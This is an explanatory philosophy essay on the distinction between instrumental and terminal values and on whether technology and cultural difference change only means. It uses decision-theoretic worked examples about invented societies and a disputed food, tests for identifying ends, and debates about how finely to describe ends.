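# Instrumental and terminal values, and whether technology and culture change only the means

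## What the question asks

People value some things as means to other things and some things for their own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates the difference with someone who wants chocolate and knows that a supermarket a mile away sells it. Driving there requires getting into the car, which requires opening its door, which requires keys, so the person pockets the keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at that supermarket. The person no longer has a reason to drive there, get into the car or carry the keys, but still likes chocolate as much as before.

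An instrumental value, or means, is something that a person or group values because they believe it will bring about something else they value. A terminal value, which philosophers also call a final value or an end, is something they value for its own sake. In the story, the car keys were an instrumental value for the shopper, and eating chocolate was the terminal value. Because an instrumental value rests on a belief about causes, news alone can remove it, whether or not the news is true. A radio report about the supermarket could make the shopper stop valuing the keys, but it would not change the shopper's taste for chocolate.

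People have used this distinction to argue that technology changes only the means by which people pursue lasting ends, and that cultures which seem to disagree about values mostly disagree about facts. Both claims are hard to test, partly because it is often unclear which of a person's values are terminal.

An obvious way to find out whether a value is instrumental or terminal is to keep asking why it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping people in need. Someone might answer that helping is good because it is good that people get what they need, that this is good because it gives them pleasure, and that pleasure is simply good. According to this argument, the questions have to end somewhere, because goodness that one thing gets from another must ultimately come from something whose goodness doesn't come from anything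 else.

Not everyone accepts the argument. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that all value comes from relations to other things, and that we could never know that something had underived value, so such value could play no part in our reasoning. The encyclopedia's answer is that something might have such value even if we can't know whether it does. John Dewey, the pragmatist, argued that it is a mistake to look for a timeless list of ends, because the world keeps changing and an end in one context is a means in another. His objection is more serious for a question about what people value, because if ends and means trade places as circumstances change, there may be no fixed set of ends for technology to leave unchanged.

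There is also the practical difficulty that someone may stop answering "why?" before reaching a terminal value. *Terminal Value*, an entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek in the wiki of a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes a student who works for good grades only to get a job. The job is the end relative to the grades, but most people want a job for the sake of other things. The entry adds that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones.

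Many things have both terminal and instrumental value. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* gives the example of someone who wants a dog for its own sake and also as a means to companionship. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that are good for their own sake includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty and friendship, but also power and a good reputation, which are among the most useful means to other ends. "Terminal" and "instrumental" therefore describe ways of valuing things rather than separate kinds of things.

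### Ends, means and where value comes from

Many writers use "intrinsic value" to mean terminal value and treat it as the opposite of instrumental value. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published 1983), Korsgaard argues that this conflates two distinctions. The distinction between ends and means is about whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness is about where a thing's value comes from. Intrinsic value comes from the thing's own nature, whether or not anyone values it as an end, while extrinsic value comes from its relations to something else.

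People can value an object for its own sake because of its history, so the two contrasts are distinct. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A perfect copy would have the same cut and fabric but not the same value, because the original's value depends on its relation to Diana. Yet an admirer need not want the dress as a means to anything else.

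Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that a wish to feel connected to Diana may help explain how people came to value her dress, without meaning that they value it only as a means to that feeling. Likewise, if an invention causes people to start valuing something new, it doesn't follow that they value it as a means.

Philosophers still disagree about how far the two contrasts diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that everything good for its own sake may be good because of its intrinsic properties. It also keeps the traditional vocabulary, in which "intrinsic value" means terminal value, as it does in many texts.

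In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) accepts Korsgaard's separation but finds a gap in it. Her example is Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He doesn't value it for its own sake or for its effects, although it may have some. So people can value a thing for the sake of something else without valuing it instrumentally, a term Langton reserves for things people value for what they bring about. Sorting everything into means and ends will therefore leave some things out, most likely keepsakes and symbols.

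### What people value and what is valuable

A miser values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it buys. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew it, and nobody valued it during that time. These examples, also from Langton, show that what people value doesn't determine what is in fact valuable, or vice versa.

The claims about technology and about cultures are mainly claims about what people value. A historian can ask whether people in 1700 valued equality between the sexes without deciding whether it was already valuable then. In *Axiological Futurism*, a paper on how to study the future of values, Danaher (2021) points out that even someone who believes in eternal moral truths has to admit that people's awareness of them and attitudes to them have changed. In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) also distinguishes describing a change in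 values from judging it. Someone who describes a change can then call it progress, regress or neither, and can use unchanging standards to do so.

Van de Poel suggests that we might understand values as beliefs about what is good, which would make the line between disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about ends less clear. A change of values would then be a change of belief, and new experience could justify it much as new evidence justifies a change of mind about anything else. The two kinds of disagreement would still differ, because one would concern beliefs about how the world is and the other beliefs about what is worth wanting in it. The claim about cultures needs that distinction whether or not values are beliefs.

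### The claim about technology

The claim is that technological change alters people's instrumental values but not their terminal values. It concerns only the effects of technology, so a religious revival that changed a society's ends would not be evidence against it.

Keeping in touch with relatives who live far away fits the claim that only the means change. A family in 1900 cared about ink, stamps and a reliable postal service. Their great-grandchildren care about phone batteries and a good signal instead. Almost everything they value as a means has changed, but hearing from their relatives matters for the same reasons as before. Many people who write about the future take the claim for granted. Danaher observes that they often expect great technological change without expecting much change in values.

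Explainability is a possible counterexample to the claim. Even the makers of a machine-learning system often cannot say why it produced a particular result. Van de Poel (2022) reports in *Understanding technology-induced value change* that, in response, people have begun to speak of explainability as a value in its own right. A defender of the claim can easily answer that people want explanations so that they can catch errors and contest unfair decisions, and that they cared about error and unfairness long before computers.

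Nickel (2025) gives a harder case in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*. Jones, an imagined teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s, saves up for computer equipment and discovers that he can talk to strangers all over the world. He and many others build a second life online with its own values, such as playful affiliation and open access. These values do not replace any that Jones held before, because he had never been in a comparable situation. Nickel calls this emergent value change, and he counts the efficiency and individualism that arose with the Industrial Revolution as further examples. The defender can reply that playful affiliation is only friendship in a new setting. That may be so, but the reply gets easier the more broadly one describes the end, and under a broad enough description nothing would count as a change in ends.

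The answer also depends on what counts as leaving ends "as they were". Danaher lists three ways a set of values can change: people can add or drop a value, widen or narrow the range of beings whose good matters to them, or re-rank what they already value. On a strict version of the claim, technology changes terminal values in none of these ways, while on a weaker version it only never adds or removes an end. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory van de Poel calls probably the most influential in the field, recognises ten basic values that he takes to be universal. In his theory no new value can appear, but the relative importance of the ten can shift. His theory therefore fits the weaker version, but any lasting shift in priorities caused by a technology would refute the strict one.

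### The claim about cultures

The claim about culture is that when two cultures disagree about values, they do so mostly because their factual beliefs or circumstances differ, not because their terminal values do. A disagreement is fundamental if it would remain even after the parties agreed on all the non-moral facts and reasoned without error. The claim is then that few disagreements between cultures are fundamental, so one counterexample will not refute it.

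Female genital cutting is a surprising example in its favour. The practice is common in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, but this doesn't mean that people there value it. Van de Poel reports surveys, which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri took from UNICEF, showing that individual support in these countries is low. On Bicchieri's account, people can all follow a norm that they privately dislike because each mistakenly thinks the others approve of it and expects them to punish anyone who deviates. Where the subject is taboo, nobody learns what the others really think, so the practice continues.

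The evidence is limited. In Chad support and prevalence are about equal, at around 45%, and in Yemen support is higher than prevalence, at 41% against 22.6%. The gap between private opinion and public practice is also not evidence about the ends of the people who do approve.

A poor society and a rich one could make very different choices because their circumstances differ, even if they care about the same things. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom van de Poel also discusses, holds that virtually everyone values freedom and autonomy, but that people living under scarcity put material sustenance and physical security first.

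Danaher takes an apparent counterexample from the philosopher Owen Flanagan's comparison of Buddhist and Western liberal communities. Liberal communities value the individual self and righteous anger, while Buddhist communities usually deny or play down the value of both. Some of this disagreement may be about facts, such as whether there is a lasting self, which Buddhist teaching denies, and whether anger helps to end injustice. But if a liberal thinks that anger at cruelty is right even when it achieves nothing, and a Buddhist who agrees about every consequence thinks it is not, their disagreement looks fundamental.

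### Why one claim can be true without the other

The claim that technology changes only people's means is independent of the claim that cultures differ only in their means. Suppose the people of one island prize family honour above everything, while those of another island, with no contact with the first, prize individual freedom. If both keep these values for a thousand years while tractors replace ploughs, technology has changed only their means, but the two cultures still differ in their ends. The second claim could also be true and the first false, if all societies shared the same ends at any given date but electricity gave every one of them a new end within a generation.

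The second world is a global version of what Nickel calls the Simple Change Model, in which nearly everyone in a society gives up one set of values and takes on another. Nickel thinks real change is often messier. He argues that during the American sexual revolution, which people commonly credit to the contraceptive pill, many African Americans and evangelicals went through different changes than the familiar story describes.

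Neither claim entails the other, but evidence about one can bear on the other. If technologies change ends, and if they reach societies at different times or affect groups differently, we should expect cultures to differ in their ends at least for a while. Schwartz traces his ten values to problems that all humans face: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. If he is right, both claims become more plausible, at least in the versions that allow priorities to shift.

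The answers affect how disputes can be resolved. If two groups share the same ends, they disagree about a punishment or a medical treatment only because they disagree about what it does, so research can in principle settle the dispute. Groups with different ends could agree on every fact and still want incompatible things, and they would have to bargain or live apart.

The claim that technology changes only means matters most to people who are planning for those who come after them. Danaher reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that we want the things we value now to continue into the future. A library's founder who believes the claim can let later trustees choose between books, microfilm and servers, and feel fairly confident that the library's purpose will last. If technology changes ends as well, the trustees may come to run the library for a purpose the founder would not recognise.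 Engineers face a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Some now design technologies around the values of the people who will use them, and van de Poel worries that those values may change after the technology is built.

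## How instrumental values follow from ends and beliefs

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, has a formula for how an agent's ends and beliefs together determine which actions it favours. The formula needs two things. One is the utility of each possible outcome, a number for how much the agent wants it. The other is the probability of each outcome given each action the agent could take. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an action A is

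EU(A) = Σ P(O|A) × U(O)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes O. In words, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the action, and adds up the results. Doing this for every action gives a ranking, and the theory recommends the action at the top.

Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* applies the formula to someone deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Her sibling therefore wants to give it. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would prefer to withhold it, but would want her to live just as much.

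The utilities in this calculation represent terminal values, and the probabilities represent factual beliefs. The value of giving penicillin follows from both, so a change in either can change it.

People can hold something as a terminal value, wanting it for its own sake, and still give it up for something they want more. Yudkowsky imagines that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her sibling would then withhold the penicillin, but that wouldn't show that her life had been only a means to something else. An outcome in the formula is a whole course of events, so "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is one outcome with a very low utility.

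### Three societies and a disputed food

Imagine three societies that all know of a food that may make children ill. Each values a healthy child at 100 and a sick child at 0. The food is pleasant, which adds 10 if it does no harm. For simplicity, assume that a child who never eats it stays healthy.

People in Society A put the risk of illness at 0.3. For them, eating the food has an expected utility of 0.7 × 110 = 77, while abstaining gives 100, so they forbid it. People in Society B put the risk at 0.01. For them, eating gives 0.99 × 110 = 108.9 and abstaining still gives 100, so they eat it. Both societies assign the same utilities, so the difference in behavior does not show that parents in B care less about their children.

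The two options are equally good when (1 − p) × 110 = 100, so the break-even risk p is 1/11, or about 9%. Two societies with these utilities will have opposite customs if one puts the risk at 8% and the other at 10%, but the same custom if one puts it at 30% and the other at 90%. The size of a disagreement about facts is therefore a poor predictor of how differently people will behave.

Society C shares B's belief that the risk is only 0.01. However, its ancestors forbade the food, and its people value obeying them at 20 for its own sake. Abstaining is worth 100 + 20 = 120 to them, more than the 108.9 from eating.

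Then someone invents a new way of cooking the food, and everyone's estimate of the risk becomes 0.01. A drops its ban and C keeps its own.

| Society | Believed risk | Eating | Abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the new method | 0.3 | 77 | 100 | Abstain |
| A, after the new method | 0.01 | 108.9 | 100 | Eat |
| B, before and after | 0.01 | 108.9 | 100 | Eat |
| C, before and after | 0.01 | 108.9 | 120 | Abstain |

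A's history fits the claim about technology. Abstaining used to be better than eating by 23 and is now worse by 8.9, though people in A still want the same things. In C, abstaining would remain better even if a cooking method removed all the risk, because eating would give only 110, compared with 120 for abstaining.

How firmly people hold to a rule is not good evidence of whether they value it for its own sake. Before the invention, abstaining was better than eating by 23 in A but by only 11.1 in C, so people in A would have given up more to keep their ban, although it was only a means to them. People in C value their ban as an end, but they would disobey their ancestors if the food were delicious enough to add 22 rather than 10, since eating it would then be worth about 120.8.

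### Why a few ends produce so many means

Two ends, healthy children and pleasant food, are enough to explain Society A's ban. The same two ends would lead its people to value clean water, firewood, cooking pots, the advice of experienced grandmothers and the path to the healer's house. Each new belief about what keeps children healthy can add to what they value as means, so a complete list would be very long and would need constant updating.

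The number of plans grows even faster. In Yudkowsky's simple version of the formula, an "action" can stand for a whole sequence of steps. He compares the number of such sequences to the number of possible 100-letter texts, which is more than 10^141 with a 26-letter alphabet. No person or machine could calculate the expected utility of every sequence.

Instrumental values make planning manageable. If a situation usually leads to a desired result, no matter how it came about, a planner can value that situation and work out separately how to reach it. The shopper in Yudkowsky's example can decide to get into the car and then work out how, without considering every way of moving a hand that might end in eating chocolate.

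Such shortcuts sometimes fail. Yudkowsky points out that nobody who wanted to get into a car to buy chocolate would rip off its door with a steam shovel, even though that would get them in. The shopper values getting in only because a person in a car can usually drive it. A sensible planner notices when a shortcut no longer leads to its usual result and considers the consequences directly. For parents in A, "avoid that food" is a similar shortcut that saves them from weighing the risk at every meal.

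People can pursue something regularly without valuing it for its own sake. Yudkowsky points out that people open car doors to get into their cars, without needing a terminal value for opening them. His example answers the possible objection that a creature which cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. If the creature knew it had to eat in order to reproduce, it would eat for that reason.

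We also can't measure how much a society has of what it values by adding up everything on its list. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, warns that adding instrumental values together may count the same value more than once. Suppose that a clean pot is valuable in A because it makes a safe meal, and a safe meal is valuable because it keeps a child healthy. Someone who assigned 100 each to the pot, the meal and the child's health would count the child's health three times.

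### Taking the consequence away

In the example, the ends are written down in advance, but real people have no such list. Yudkowsky notes that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" don't feel like different kinds of moral belief. To tell them apart, he suggests asking "Would you do X if Y?", though he warns that misleading dilemmas can give the wrong answer.

The simplest question of this form is whether people would keep the practice without the consequence that is supposed to justify it. If the food were harmless, people in A would stop avoiding it, but people in C would not. The new cooking method tests this in practice, because it makes the food harmless and we can see who still avoids it.

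But a society can drop a practice that it partly valued for its own sake. Society D, for example, puts the risk at 0.3, as A first did, and values obeying the ancestors at 5. Abstaining is worth 105 to D both before and after the invention, while the value of eating rises from 77 to 108.9. D therefore gives up the ban and looks just like A from the outside, but its people have lost something they cared about. The removal test will miss any terminal value attached to the ban that is worth less than 8.9, the amount by which eating is better when that value is left out.

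The opposite mistake is also possible, because people may keep a practice that was only ever a means, whether out of habit, because nobody has recalculated since the risk fell, or because they had another reason all along. Society E, for example, agrees with C about the risk of illness but doesn't care about obedience for its own sake. Its people think breaking the ban carries a 0.2 chance of a ruined harvest, a loss of 100. This lowers the value of eating by 20, to 88.9, against 100 for abstaining. The margin is 11.1, as in C, and E too will keep the ban when the cooking improves. To distinguish E from C, one would have to change people's beliefs about the harvest, for example by showing them villages that have eaten the food for years and still have full granaries.

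People who are asked to imagine that a consequence is absent may also fail to do so. A mother in A who agrees to suppose that the food is safe may still picture a feverish child when she answers. Her refusal would then be evidence of what she fears rather than of what she values for its own sake.

A sceptic can also propose a new consequence as the motive whenever someone removes one. The sceptic might say that the people of C obey only for the warm feeling that obedience gives them. Yudkowsky describes a philosopher who argues similarly that a mother helps her son only for her own happiness. When someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of a truck's path, the philosopher answers that she did it for the importance she attached to that decision.

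Yudkowsky argues that the reply confuses the utility of outcomes with the expected utility of actions. The mother chose the action with the highest expected utility, but that is true of any choice the formula recommends, so it doesn't show which outcomes she wanted. She had to imagine her son alive to act, and imagining is a state of mind, but she imagined her son, not her own feelings about him. This argument defeats the claim that all ends must be feelings. It doesn't establish what the people of C want, since some people may well obey because it feels good.

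### Offering another way to the same result

Another approach is to offer a different way of getting the same consequence. When the shopper in Yudkowsky's story hears that the supermarket's chocolate is gone, he immediately orders a chocolate pizza by telephone. This is good evidence that he never cared about the drive for its own sake.

A doctor could run the same test on the food by offering a medicine that reliably prevents the illness. People in A would take it and start eating the food, because the medicine protects their children as well as the ban does. People in C would decline, because eating the food would still mean disobeying their ancestors. Perhaps people in C only want to feel that they have obeyed. To test this, the doctor could offer them a drug that produces the feeling without the obedience. If they refused it, that explanation would look much weaker.

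The British philosopher G. E. Moore used a similar comparison against the view that only pleasure is good. He argued that a life of intensely pleasurable but illusory experiences would not be the best life (*Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). If only pleasure mattered, it would make no difference whether the experiences were real.

The substitution test can mislead if people doubt the substitute or if the offer includes something extra. Parents in A who distrust the doctor or fear side effects will refuse the medicine, even though their ban is purely a means. An over-generous offer causes the opposite error. If the doctor adds a gift worth 15 for every family that eats the food, eating becomes worth 125 to a family in C, against 120 for abstaining. The family accepts, but only because the gift makes it worth giving up something it values for its own sake.

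Some refusals don't fit either category, because a person can treat something as irreplaceable without valuing it as an end. Langton's Rudolph would presumably refuse to swap his wedding ring for an identical one from the same jeweller, although on her account he doesn't value it for its own sake.

### Imagining the thing alone

Moore is better known for a test that takes away everything else at once. In *The Ideal*, the sixth chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he proposes that we find out what has intrinsic value by asking which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". The test can stop us from mistaking what we cannot do without for what is good in itself. People in A may consider their ban precious because their children's health seems to depend on it. But if they imagine a world containing only people who avoid a food, with no children to protect, they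 should see that the avoidance is worth nothing to them.

Moore used his test to ask what is good. To use it to learn what the people of a society value, we have to ask how they would judge the thing in isolation, and treat the answer as evidence about them.

The adapted test works badly for C. Obeying the ancestors requires ancestors, a ban and a food to avoid, so we can't isolate the obedience from these things and still have obedience to judge. The difficulty comes from Moore's assumption, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on properties it has apart from its relations to other things. Not all of his contemporaries agreed, and the philosopher A. C. Ewing later argued that some relations should count. Princess Diana's dress would fail Moore's test for the same reason as C's obedience.

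Moore pointed out another mistake, assuming that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes whose value differs from that sum "organic unities". In *The Ideal* he compares a quantity of pleasure alone with an enjoyment that contains the same quantity. The enjoyment may be much better than the pleasure, and sometimes much worse, so its value cannot come from the pleasure alone. Knowledge is another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in *Principia Ethica* he thought knowledge had little or no value in itself, but was a necessary part of one of the greatest goods, the appreciation of beauty that really exists.

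C's values could have this structure. Its people may assign a value of 0 to going without a certain food and 0 to the mere existence of an old ban on it, but 20 to going without the food because of the ban. If we tested the parts separately, we would find nothing of value and might conclude that the custom must serve some hidden purpose, such as health, when its people value keeping the ban as an end.

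Even when we can consider something in isolation, our judgments of its value may not be stable. Moore asked his readers to compare a beautiful world of mountains, rivers and sunsets that nobody would ever see with an ugly one. He judged the beautiful world better, and concluded that beauty was good even with nobody to enjoy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote later in the same book that beauty on its own had little or perhaps no value, and in *Ethics* (1912) he implicitly denied that it had any. Since Moore invented the test and reached different answers about his own example, we should be cautious about relying on a single answer from anyone else.

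### What choices leave undecided

Before the new cooking method arrives, A and C both avoid the food. From this alone, an observer can't tell whether a society thinks the food is dangerous or reveres its ancestors. The observer could gather evidence from other choices, for instance by offering bets that a child who eats the food will fall ill. Someone from A should accept much worse odds than someone from C.

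Frank Ramsey developed the theory behind this idea in the 1920s, and the statistician Leonard Savage published his version in 1954. The theory reverses the derivation at the start of this section by starting from a person's preferences among actions. If those preferences are consistent in certain ways, we can work out probabilities and utilities that would produce them. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* stresses that such a person need not calculate anything or even have the concept of expected utility. They only have to act as if they were maximising it.

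But the recovered probabilities depend on the assumption that a given consequence has the same utility in every state of the world. In Savage's framework, an action gives a consequence for each possible state, and here the states might be "the food would make this child ill" and "it would not". Tsakas (2023) shows in *Belief identification by proxy* that, without this assumption, we can replace a person's probabilities with any others, provided that none of them is zero, and rescale the utilities in each state to compensate. Every possible action then has the same expected utility as before, because expected utility multiplies each state's probability by the utility of the consequence in that state.

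A's people think there is a 0.3 chance that the food would harm a child. Suppose we say instead that they put it at 0.01, as C does. To keep the expected utilities the same, we multiply all utilities in the harmful state by 0.3/0.01 = 30, and all utilities in the harmless state by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.707. Abstaining is now worth 3,000 if the food would have made the child ill and about 70.7 if it would not, so its expected utility is 0.01 × 3,000 + 0.99 × 70.7, or about 100, as before. Eating is worth 0 in the harmful state and about 77.8 in the harmless one, so its expected utility is again 77.

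On this second reading, the people of A think the food is almost certainly safe but value a healthy child enormously if the child has narrowly escaped harm. No sensible anthropologist would attribute such strange values to them. But we reject this reading because of what we already think about parents, since every choice A's people make between actions of this kind fits both readings equally well. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* therefore says that, within expected utility theory, we cannot test whether the probabilities in Savage's model are the person's real beliefs.

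The assumption that utilities stay the same across states is sometimes false. Tsakas describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it would then be worth twice as much to her, her indifference implies that she thinks his chance of recovery is about 82%. The bets that seemed able to separate A from C have the same weakness, since a family with a sick child may need money more than a family with a healthy one.

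It may also be unclear which consequences count as the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the supposedly unique probability is unique only relative to a choice of what counts as a constant outcome, and there are often several reasonable choices. An observer of C has to decide whether "a healthy child" and "a healthy child and the ancestors obeyed" are the same outcome. An observer who leaves out the ancestors will have to explain C's abstinence some other way, probably by wrongly assuming that its people fear the food.

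Savage admitted in a letter to the mathematician Robert Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, that the problem was serious, but he added that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Watching people respond to a new technology is of limited help in telling the two explanations apart. When A drops its ban, the ordinary explanation is that A's estimate of the risk fell from 0.3 to 0.01. The strange explanation also fits if A's estimate fell from 0.01 to about 1 in 4,200. An observer can rule out the strange explanation only by knowing what people in A believe about the new method, not just what they do. Baccelli (2019) reaches a related result about people who can influence the events they bet on, as cooks can influence whether a meal makes someone ill. In general, observing how these people use their influence isn't enough to identify their beliefs.

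Tsakas proposes a way around the problem. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial without knowing it, and his wife knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. She cares whether he recovers, but once that is settled she has no reason to care which of the two he took. Her bets on whether he took the drug therefore measure her beliefs without interference from her wishes, provided each bet counts only if he recovers or only if he doesn't.

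An invented example shows how to work out her original belief this way. Suppose her bets imply a 60% chance that he took the drug if he recovers, and a 30% chance that he took it if he stays paralysed. She knows that the overall chance he took the drug is 50%, and the weighted average of the two figures equals 50% only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at two-thirds. By the ordinary rules of probability, she must then give him an 80% chance of recovery with the drug and about 53% with the placebo. The 53% is the chance she would have given him had there been no trial.

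The method still needs an assumption, which would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects, because she would then care whether he had taken it. But it is easier to defend than the assumption that a wife is indifferent to her husband's health. Researchers can also ask people directly what they believe, or give different groups different information and compare their choices, as some experiments do.

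An anthropologist could adapt the trial to Society C by serving the food from two kinds of pot, one of which people think makes it safer. The bets might confirm that people in C put the risk of illness at 0.01, so fear of illness can't explain why they avoid the food. But the bets wouldn't distinguish C from E, where people avoid the food for the sake of the harvest, unless the anthropologist also asked about the harvest.

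## When two values count as the same end

Anyone who asks whether a society has kept its ends has to decide how finely to describe them, just as the observer of Society C has to decide how finely to describe the outcomes its people care about. Imagine a farming village that holds a feast every autumn after the harvest. Tractors and supermarkets arrive, most villagers stop farming, and a street party in June replaces the feast. The villagers have lost their end if it was "a good harvest feast", but they have kept it if it was "living well". On the second description, though, they would also have kept it if they had stopped meeting altogether and come to think that living well meant spending every evening alone.

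The claims about technology and culture both depend on how broadly we describe ends. A defender of the claim that technology changes only the means can protect it from any evidence by describing ends broadly enough, while a critic can describe them so narrowly that almost any invention refutes it. Similarly, two cultures that agree about nothing else share an end if we describe it as broadly as "living well".

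According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, Aristotle thought that we don't reason about our final end "formally considered", which is whatever we pursue for its own sake and pursue everything else for. We take that end for granted and reason about what it consists in. If he was right, a hermit and a general have the same final end, but its description is so broad that sharing it is no evidence that they value the same things. A similar worry applies when the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker explain changing behavior by stable tastes for broad "commodities" such as health.

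### Privacy at three levels

A woman in 1900 seals her letters and tells nobody outside her family that she has tuberculosis. Her great-granddaughter locks her phone with a passcode but writes about her own illness online for thousands of strangers. Do they both value privacy?

Described narrowly, the older woman's end is that nobody else opens her letters. Her great-granddaughter doesn't write letters, so she doesn't share this end. But this difference isn't very interesting, because the older woman presumably sealed her letters only to keep people from knowing what was in them.

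On a broad description, both women want other people to respect them, so the end has stayed the same. But by that description, it would also have stayed the same if the great-granddaughter had wanted no privacy and felt respected when neighbours walked in without knocking.

A description between these extremes is more useful, but there is more than one. "I decide who learns about my personal life" fits both women, since the older one decided to tell almost nobody and the younger one decided to tell everyone. "Personal matters stay in the family" fits only the older woman. The two descriptions are about equally general, so we can't choose between them just by avoiding the extremes. We have to find out what the older woman wanted. If she kept quiet only because she feared that nobody would marry her daughters, her silence was a means. If she would have thought it wrong to publicise an illness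 even when it did no harm, the second description is closer to the truth.

### Causes of an end and parts of it

Two friends take a taxi to a restaurant and talk until midnight. The taxi helped cause their good evening, while the conversation was part of it. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds both relations in Aristotle. His examples of causes are a cloak that covers the body in the cold and a drug that relieves pain. He contrasts these with a constituent of an end, whose existence in itself counts as achieving the end, wholly or in part. Philosophers often call a constituent a constitutive means.

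The friends want the taxi because of a belief about what it will cause, so they could stop wanting it if they learned that a road was closed. Learning a fact like that couldn't convince them that conversation has no place in a good evening. They might change their minds about that too, but only by changing their view of what a good evening is.

Some friends meet at a restaurant to spend the evening talking. A technology that replaces a causal means, such as a new train line to the restaurant, leaves the evening itself unchanged. If the friends start watching films in silence instead of talking, they have replaced part of the evening, though they may still say they want "a good evening". They may always have been just as happy to watch a film, in which case they have only found another way to have the kind of evening they wanted. Or they may now want a different kind of evening.

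Constitutive means also complicate the claim about cultures. Everyone in two villages might want to be a good host, but in one village a good host serves the guests and eats after they leave, while in the other a good host eats with them. The villagers may disagree about which custom makes guests feel welcome, and they could settle that by asking the guests. But they might agree about how guests feel and still disagree about what hospitality consists in. That disagreement would be fundamental, even though they would describe their end in the same words.

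### Making a vague end definite

Many ends are too vague to act on. In *Specificationism*, Millgram, Adler and Rips (2008) use the example of Aramis, an automated transport system on which French government bodies and their contractor, Matra Transport, spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and ride there without changing or stopping on the way. Nobody could order a single part from that description, however much someone who spends hours in traffic might want the system built. The planners would first have to decide exactly what they wanted.

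Philosophers use the term "specification" for working out more precisely what an end is. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats it as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct from deducing an action from a rule and from looking for means to an end. Planners who compare two motors are looking for a means, but when they ask whether strangers should have to share a cabin, they are working out what they want the motor for.

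*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that many philosophers reject the view that practical reasoning is only about means. Aurel Kolnai titled an essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle held the related view that finding and specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem.

It would be odd to call specifying ends a form of reasoning if people could specify them however they liked. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson points out that the best way to specify an end depends partly on the person's other ends, which may conflict with it. For example, someone who wants to be a good parent and a good surgeon has reason not to define good parenting as being at home every evening. People may also sometimes have to act before they can finish specifying what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* suggests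 that perhaps nobody can adequately work out how to make an omelette from the available ingredients without starting to cook.

Richardson answers sceptics with examples of how ordinary people could reason like this about their ultimate ends. A society's ends can also become more specific without anyone reasoning about them, as when children grow up with one way of spending a good evening and never think of another.

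Whether a new specification is a new end depends on what people preferred before. Suppose that Aramis's planners had never considered whether strangers should share a cabin. If they then choose private cabins, they fill a gap in their preferences without giving up anything they wanted. But if they come to prefer a vehicle that stops at every station, and not just because it is cheaper, they have reversed an earlier preference and now have a different end, even if they still call it Aramis.

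New technologies often expose gaps of this kind. Nickel's teenager in Sacramento had probably never considered whether an evening of anonymous play with strangers was better than one with his classmates. When he bought computer equipment and began to prefer the strangers, he didn't have to reverse any earlier preference. A defender of the claim about technology can say that the teenager's old ends survived, but not that he merely found a new means to them, if those ends left the question open.

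### Reinterpreting a value or replacing it

Isaiah Berlin held that there are many distinct values, that we can't explain them in terms of one another, and that they sometimes conflict in ways that force tragic choices. Ronald Dworkin thought that genuine values support each other. He argued that if liberty and equality seem to conflict, we have probably misunderstood at least one of them, and that we should look for an interpretation that removes the conflict and adopt it if it also fits our earlier commitments about that value.

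Neither Berlin nor Dworkin wrote directly about value change, but their views suggest different ways to understand, for example, growing concern about the climate. A follower of Berlin might say that young people value protecting nature where their grandparents valued economic growth, and that the two generations are in conflict. A follower of Dworkin might say that both generations value justice, and that the younger one has extended it to the people whom emissions will harm.

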